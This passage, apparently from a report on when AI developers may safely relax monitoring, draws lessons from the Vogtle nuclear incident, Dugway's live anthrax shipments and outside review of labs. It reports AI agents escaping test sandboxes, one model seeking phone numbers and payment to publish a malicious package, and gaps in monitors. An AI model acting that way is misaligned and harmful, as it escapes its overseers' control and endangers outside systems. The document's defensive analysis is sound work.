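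These controls work better against mistakes than against sabotage, because an employee who is allowed to edit the approved list can add a configuration to it. The developer should therefore have a second person approve such edits. The controls also recognise only differences that the system can detect, such as a new tool given to the model, and miss a supplier's update that lets an existing tool do more.

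### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case applies the same idea to the whole argument. It connects claims to measurements from the running system, so the developer finds out when a claim may no longer hold. Cârlan and others, whose proposal Lee and colleagues describe, call these measurements safety performance indicators. Software monitors them and helps people revise the argument when the system changes. Cârlan and others demonstrated the method on a safety case about cyberattacks.

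For the hospital, one indicator could be the number of attempts to send data from the server to anything other than the terminals, which is expected to be zero. If the server records one, the software marks the claim that the network is closed as doubtful, and then marks the decisions that depended on it, including the decision to turn the monitor off. Staff would not need to remember that this decision depended on the claim.

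This method depends on measurements that someone could forget to take or take badly. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case note that a logging system can't detect its own gaps. Some claims are also hard to measure. A count of blocked requests, for instance, doesn't show whether the staff are honest. A developer therefore still needs expiry dates for the claims it can't measure, and it has to keep some monitoring on to supply the indicators.

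An updated system can pass its ordinary tests and still be less safe than before. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, calls the question of whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system "assurance renewal" and treats it separately. It suggests running the updated version on a fixed set of normal and difficult tests, then trying it in a limited deployment before giving it full authority. The same approach would suit a language model that has been updated or given a new tool.

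Many developers may be unfamiliar with using a safety case throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on safety cases for alignment for rarely treating them this way, although the industries that developed safety cases do.

### How nuclear plants relax their safeguards

The US nuclear industry has long used fewer safeguards when a plant seems to need them less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications*, its model rules for Westinghouse plants, define six operating modes, from power operation to refuelling. The modes depend on the state of the nuclear reaction, the power level, the coolant temperature, and whether the bolts on the reactor's lid are tight.

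Each equipment rule at a nuclear plant applies in specified operating modes. Control rods, for instance, must work during startup and power operation. With limited exceptions, a plant may enter a mode only when the checks for that mode are up to date. After every refuelling, operators must compare the core's behaviour with predictions before they return to full operation. An AI developer could treat turning on a web tool as entering a new mode, and require the checks for that mode to pass first.

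A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations), lets a nuclear plant's owner make some changes to the plant without the regulator's approval. The owner needs approval if a change requires changing the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents and malfunctions the owner has already analysed. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes to the design limits of barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the approved methods of analysis.

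The owner makes the first judgment, as AI developers do, but must write down its reasons and report its changes at least every 24 months. The question about new types of accident would be the most useful for AI, because answering it doesn't require a reliable estimate of probability. The hospital's software team could have seen that a tool for running code made new kinds of harm possible, even if it had no idea how likely they were.

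### Vogtle

These rules did not prevent a serious incident at the Vogtle plant in Georgia on 20 March 1990. One of its reactors had been shut down for refuelling for about four weeks. NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), a preliminary account, explains that workers had taken out of service one of the transformers supplying the reactor's safety equipment and dismantled one of its two emergency diesel generators. The hatches of the containment, the structure that holds in radiation, were open.

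A truck backed into a support for the power line to the transformer still in use. The other generator started but shut itself down after 80 seconds, and a second attempt also failed. For 36 minutes the plant could not cool the reactor core, and the coolant warmed from 90 to 136°F, still well below boiling. Operators then started the generator with most of its automatic shutoffs bypassed. Other parts of the site had electricity throughout, but the plant had no procedure for connecting it to the equipment without power.

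The notice warned that plants had considerable freedom to remove equipment during shutdown if they considered only the minimum requirements, and that pressure to restart quickly could lead them to work on a system and its backup at the same time. *Fission Stories #45*, from the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the sensor that stopped the generator had failed 69 times since 1985, and nobody had fixed it.

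The incident led to a broad study, the NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993). The NRC staff concluded that the public had been adequately protected, but traced the main weaknesses to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'" Shutdown could account for a fairly substantial share of a plant's total risk of core damage. The NRC's fire protection requirements did not apply during shutdown, even though maintenance work could make a fire more likely. Among other improvements, the staff wanted an independent safety review of each shutdown plan and any later changes to it.

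Vogtle is a good warning for AI developers because the plant already had rules for each operating mode. The rules for the quietest modes were weaker because people had assumed that little could go wrong in them. OpenAI made a similar assumption when it left its monitor off in tests it believed were contained.

### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer can combine models, tools, users and data in far more ways than it could test, whereas nuclear engineers can list a reactor's states in a short table. Lee and colleagues add that engineers design a plant to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. It is also hard to judge whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident when nobody has a reliable estimate of that likelihood before the change.

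AI systems also differ from reactors because an attacker or a misbehaving model may search for a connection that somebody forgot to close. Data on how often equipment fails by accident is therefore a poor guide to how long a weakness in an AI system will go unused. A regulator must also approve some changes to a nuclear plant before the owner makes them, whereas AI developers can usually decide for themselves and explain later or not at all.

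Vogtle's operators could not reassemble a diesel generator in 36 minutes, but an AI developer that has kept a monitor ready can turn it back on almost immediately. The developer therefore has less reason than nuclear plant operators to wait for proof that something is wrong before doing so. But it cannot recover conversations and logs that it chose not to keep.

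## How much checking should remain after a route is judged absent?

A developer that switches off a monitor because it sees no route to harm loses a way of learning that it was wrong, as Anthropic found at Irregular. Some checking should therefore continue, but it can be a different kind that takes far fewer resources than the checking the developer removed.

### Watching the assumption

A monitor can look for the harm itself, or for signs that the developer's reason for monitoring less is false. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples worries that its summariser might attack an outside computer. The hospital could look for the harm by having a second language model read every request and summary for signs of an attack. It could also check the assumption that the server can't reach outside computers, using a counter that raises an alarm if the server contacts anything except the three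 terminals. This counter is like the indicator in a dynamic safety case.

The counter records only an address, a time and an amount of data, so it needs very little computation and reveals almost nothing about patients. It should also produce few false alarms, because the count is normally zero. By contrast, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless summary in 1,000 would produce a false alarm about every other day at 500 summaries a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

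Watching the assumption can also give an earlier warning. Anthropic describes what Claude Mythos 5 did at Irregular before it published its malicious package. It needed an email address to open an account at the package registry, and a phone number to get an email address. It looked for a free phone service, tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, and then found a free email provider that worked. An alarm on outside connections would have gone off near the start of this search, whereas a monitor for attacks might not have raised an alert until the upload.

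Other assumptions need different alarms. If the model should see only one patient's file at a time, the hospital can plant a record for an invented patient and raise an alarm if that name appears in another patient's summary. If 20 people should have access, the hospital can flag a 21st account.

An alarm covering only OpenAI's sandboxes would have missed the agents leaving through an internal package service in July, because that service was supposed to use the internet. OpenAI would have had to look for unusual traffic from the service, which is harder than checking whether there is any traffic. A counter also reads zero when it is broken, so the hospital should regularly make a test connection to confirm that the alarm works, and keep the counter on equipment the model can't reach.

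### A rule for deciding which checks to keep

A developer can compare the yearly cost of a check with the loss it should prevent. It should keep the check if

C < p × u × L × s

C is the cost of the check, including delays, wrongly blocked work and lost privacy as well as money. The chance that the developer wrongly judged the route absent is p, and u is the chance that someone, or the model itself, uses an open route during the year. L is the loss if that happens, and s is the share of that loss the check would prevent.

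Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 2%, u is 10%, L is $50 million and s is 60%. The check is then worth

0.02 × 0.10 × $50,000,000 × 0.60 = $60,000 a year.

With these numbers, the developer should keep a $5,000 alarm but not a $150,000 team of reviewers. It should value each check only by the loss it prevents beyond what the other checks already prevent. If the alarm prevents 50% of the loss and adding a second language model would raise that to 60%, the second model is worth only $10,000 a year.

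When p is hard to estimate, the developer can calculate how small it would have to be to justify dropping a check. With the other numbers unchanged, a $6,000 check is worth keeping unless p is below 0.2%. Anyone who wants to drop it has to be more than 99.8% sure that the route is absent, and colleagues can examine the evidence and challenge that confidence.

The result is still very uncertain. If p, u and L could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the check could be worth anything from about $2,200 to $1.6 million. The rule is therefore most useful for checks that are very cheap or very expensive.

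The figure also covers only one year. If nobody discovers the mistake, a route with a 10% chance of being used each year has a 41% chance of being used within five years. A check that exposes the mistake in the first week also prevents losses in later years, so the one-year figure understates the value of checking assumptions.

The rule works even less well for catastrophic losses. If L is $50 billion, the same check is worth $60 million a year, and almost any check passes. The answer can also depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. A developer may also count only its own losses. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it might value the check at $1.2 million and leave other people to bear the rest of the risk. For such harms, a developer should keep at least one working check on each assumption whatever the result, and use the rule only to choose among additional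 checks.

### What a sample of records can find

Developers often review a sample of records to save effort, as Anthropic did with most of its tests before July 2026. Anthropic later counted six affected runs among 141,006, a rate so low that a small sample would find few, if any.

If reviewers choose a fraction f of the runs at random and recognise every affected run they see, the chance that they miss all six is about (1 − f)⁶, so the chance that they find at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)⁶.

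| Share of runs reviewed | Number of runs | Chance of finding at least one affected run | The same, if reviewers recognise only half of them | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 39% | 54,992 | 95% | 73% | 13% |

The values in the last column are so low because two of the three incidents each happened in a single run. Even a sample large enough to reveal the problem would probably miss at least one of the victims. Once a sample turns up one case, the developer has to search every record, so it needs to have kept the ones it didn't sample. A full search can be practical, as it was for Anthropic.

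Checking each distinct test environment is better than sampling runs. An open internet connection is a feature of the environment, so one attempt to reach an outside page can reveal it before any model has used it, while a review of runs finds it only afterwards. If the 141,006 runs had used 1,000 different environments (a made-up figure), 1,000 quick connection tests would have covered them all. But a setting can change between runs, so a developer should repeat the test before every evaluation, as Anthropic now asks. A connection test also can't find a software flaw that a model has yet to discover.

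A review that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate of a problem is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5% and solve for r, we get about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a case, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

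A clean sample of 1,410 runs would therefore be consistent with a rate as high as 0.21%, or about 300 affected runs in Anthropic's full set. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 23,500 future runs will go wrong, a developer would need about 70,500 clean runs. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad runs, the developer would need twice as many.

The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against Claude in auto mode, and all of them failed. If those trials were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts or to a new model.

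### Live anthrax with a death certificate

Pathogen laboratories have long relaxed safeguards on material they believe is harmless. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, killed anthrax spores with radiation and shipped them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. Under US rules, a laboratory with even one live anthrax spore had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but a laboratory with only dead spores was exempt. Laboratories could therefore handle a batch with much less oversight once Dugway had certified it as dead.

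In May 2015 a private company found live spores in one of these shipments. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had tested 86 batches since 2004 and issued a "death certificate" for every one. It retested the 33 batches it still had, using a new CDC method, and found live spores in 17. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors over the period. The Army's investigators concluded that the shipments had not endangered public health, because other safeguards had worked.

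Dugway did run a final check, but it was a poor one. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* summarises a Pentagon review, which found that Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share at any of the four military laboratories that handled anthrax. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's runs, if a batch contained ten live spores, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one. Dugway also began testing very soon after the radiation treatment, and damaged spores can take so long to start growing that a short test misses them.

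Some spores may have recovered in storage. The Army's investigators could not tell whether the new method would have detected live spores at the time of the original tests. If not, a batch could pass a good test and become dangerous later, and only a repeated check would reveal the change.

Inspectors did not catch the problem either. They came every two to three years and reviewed written procedures and the state of the building, but not how Dugway produced the material. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits. The Army also found evidence that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared death certificates.

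The main reform reversed the default, so that anthrax treated after early June 2015 still counts as live unless the laboratory meets strict conditions. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inactivated Bacillus anthracis and Bacillus cereus Biovar anthracis* (2017) sets out these conditions. The laboratory must first validate its method by testing all of the treated material. The treatment must have a safety margin, such as being strong enough to kill 100 times as many cells as the sample contains. With chemical treatments, the laboratory must then test at least 10% of each later batch, for a total of at least two weeks. It must also add at least 100 live spores to part of a treated sample, to check that leftover chemicals don't stop the test from detecting them. The hospital's test connection serves the same purpose.

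The Federal Select Agent Program requires more checking for some methods of making samples safe than for others. Its *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins* requires a test of every sample if a laboratory has only filtered the pathogen out, because any pathogen that passes through the filter hasn't been destroyed. For preserved tissue, the program may not require further tests once the laboratory has validated the method. AI developers could vary their checks in a similar way. A server with no network hardware might need a traffic counter and an occasional inspection, while a sandbox behind a software filter needs constant monitoring.

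It is less clear how well the reforms worked. By March 2018 the Department of Defense had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations, but GAO found that the department had no way to measure whether they were effective. Regulators also lacked basic figures on failures. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 cases of incomplete inactivation at US laboratories from 2003 to 2015, of which the regulator had initially counted only ten. The true total is unknown, partly because the reporting forms did not ask about such failures until 2017.

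The same gap makes it hard to estimate p for AI systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if that count is right, we can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing in how many uses such an incident could have occurred. Dugway's rate, 17 out of 33, is weak evidence about AI systems, but it is a good reason to distrust a low p based only on certificates from the people who did the work.

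AI developers can test every network connection, because testing one doesn't use it up. Dugway didn't have that advantage with its spores. The Army's investigators objected that the only way to guarantee a batch contains no live spores is to test all of it, which leaves nothing to use. They thought the rule was impossible to meet and held back research, and they recommended exempting amounts too small to infect anyone.

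### Reviewers from outside

Dugway learned of its mistake from an outside company. In 2026 AI developers began letting outsiders look for mistakes in their monitoring. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

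The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps a developer has missed. It also shows that the remaining checks need to be tested themselves, since a developer that relies on a few checks is more exposed when one fails.

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for a longer period, could go further. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, subject to limited redactions. METR can say so publicly if it considers the redactions excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

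Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison against Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a fair criticism of any claim that METR has audited the whole company. But a small team could still usefully check relaxed monitoring by asking for a list of every configuration in which a monitor is off, picking some at random, and testing whether the stated reason is true.

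OpenAI's programme is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo's part is the most relevant to unmonitored use. Over four months, its team of six will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

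Critics mostly object that these assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

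Access to messages and staff greatly helps an assessor find false assumptions. Before the Hugging Face attack, different teams at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem, and an assessor who could read their messages might have put the parts together. An assessor who sees only a monitor's records can't learn much about uses the monitor didn't cover.

The blogger thezvi also notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That omission is serious here because a developer may have a sound policy on when to relax monitoring and still apply it to a sandbox nobody has tested.

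Outside reviewers can also be short of time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Reviews like these can test whether a developer's decisions are sound, but they happen too rarely to replace a daily alarm.

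### Whether the remaining checks cost too much

The obvious objection to the remaining checks is that they bring back the costs, delays and intrusions the developer relaxed its monitoring to avoid. Each check may be reasonable alone, but together they can take up much of a small team's time. The Department of Defense objected similarly to video surveillance in its pathogen laboratories, one of the measures proposed after Dugway. Its officials said the select agent rules did not require it and the laboratories had no funding to maintain it.

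The objection is weak where a structural barrier makes a step impossible. To guard against an attack on outside computers, the hospital needs only a traffic counter, a test connection and an occasional inspection of the cables. None of these delays a summary, blocks a harmless request or requires anyone to read about a patient.

The objection that the remaining checks bring back the problems of full monitoring is stronger when a developer relaxes monitoring because it trusts the users. A vetted security team's ordinary requests look like attacks, so there is no simple count that should stay at zero. Someone has to examine the requests, which restores some of the intrusion and false alarms that the exemption was supposed to remove. Keeping the monitoring data with the customer reduces the loss of privacy, but somebody still has to review it. A provider that finds this too much work can narrow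 the exemption, for example to a fixed list of systems that the team has permission to attack. An alarm on traffic to any other address would then take little work to run, provided that the model runs where the provider or the customer can see its connections.
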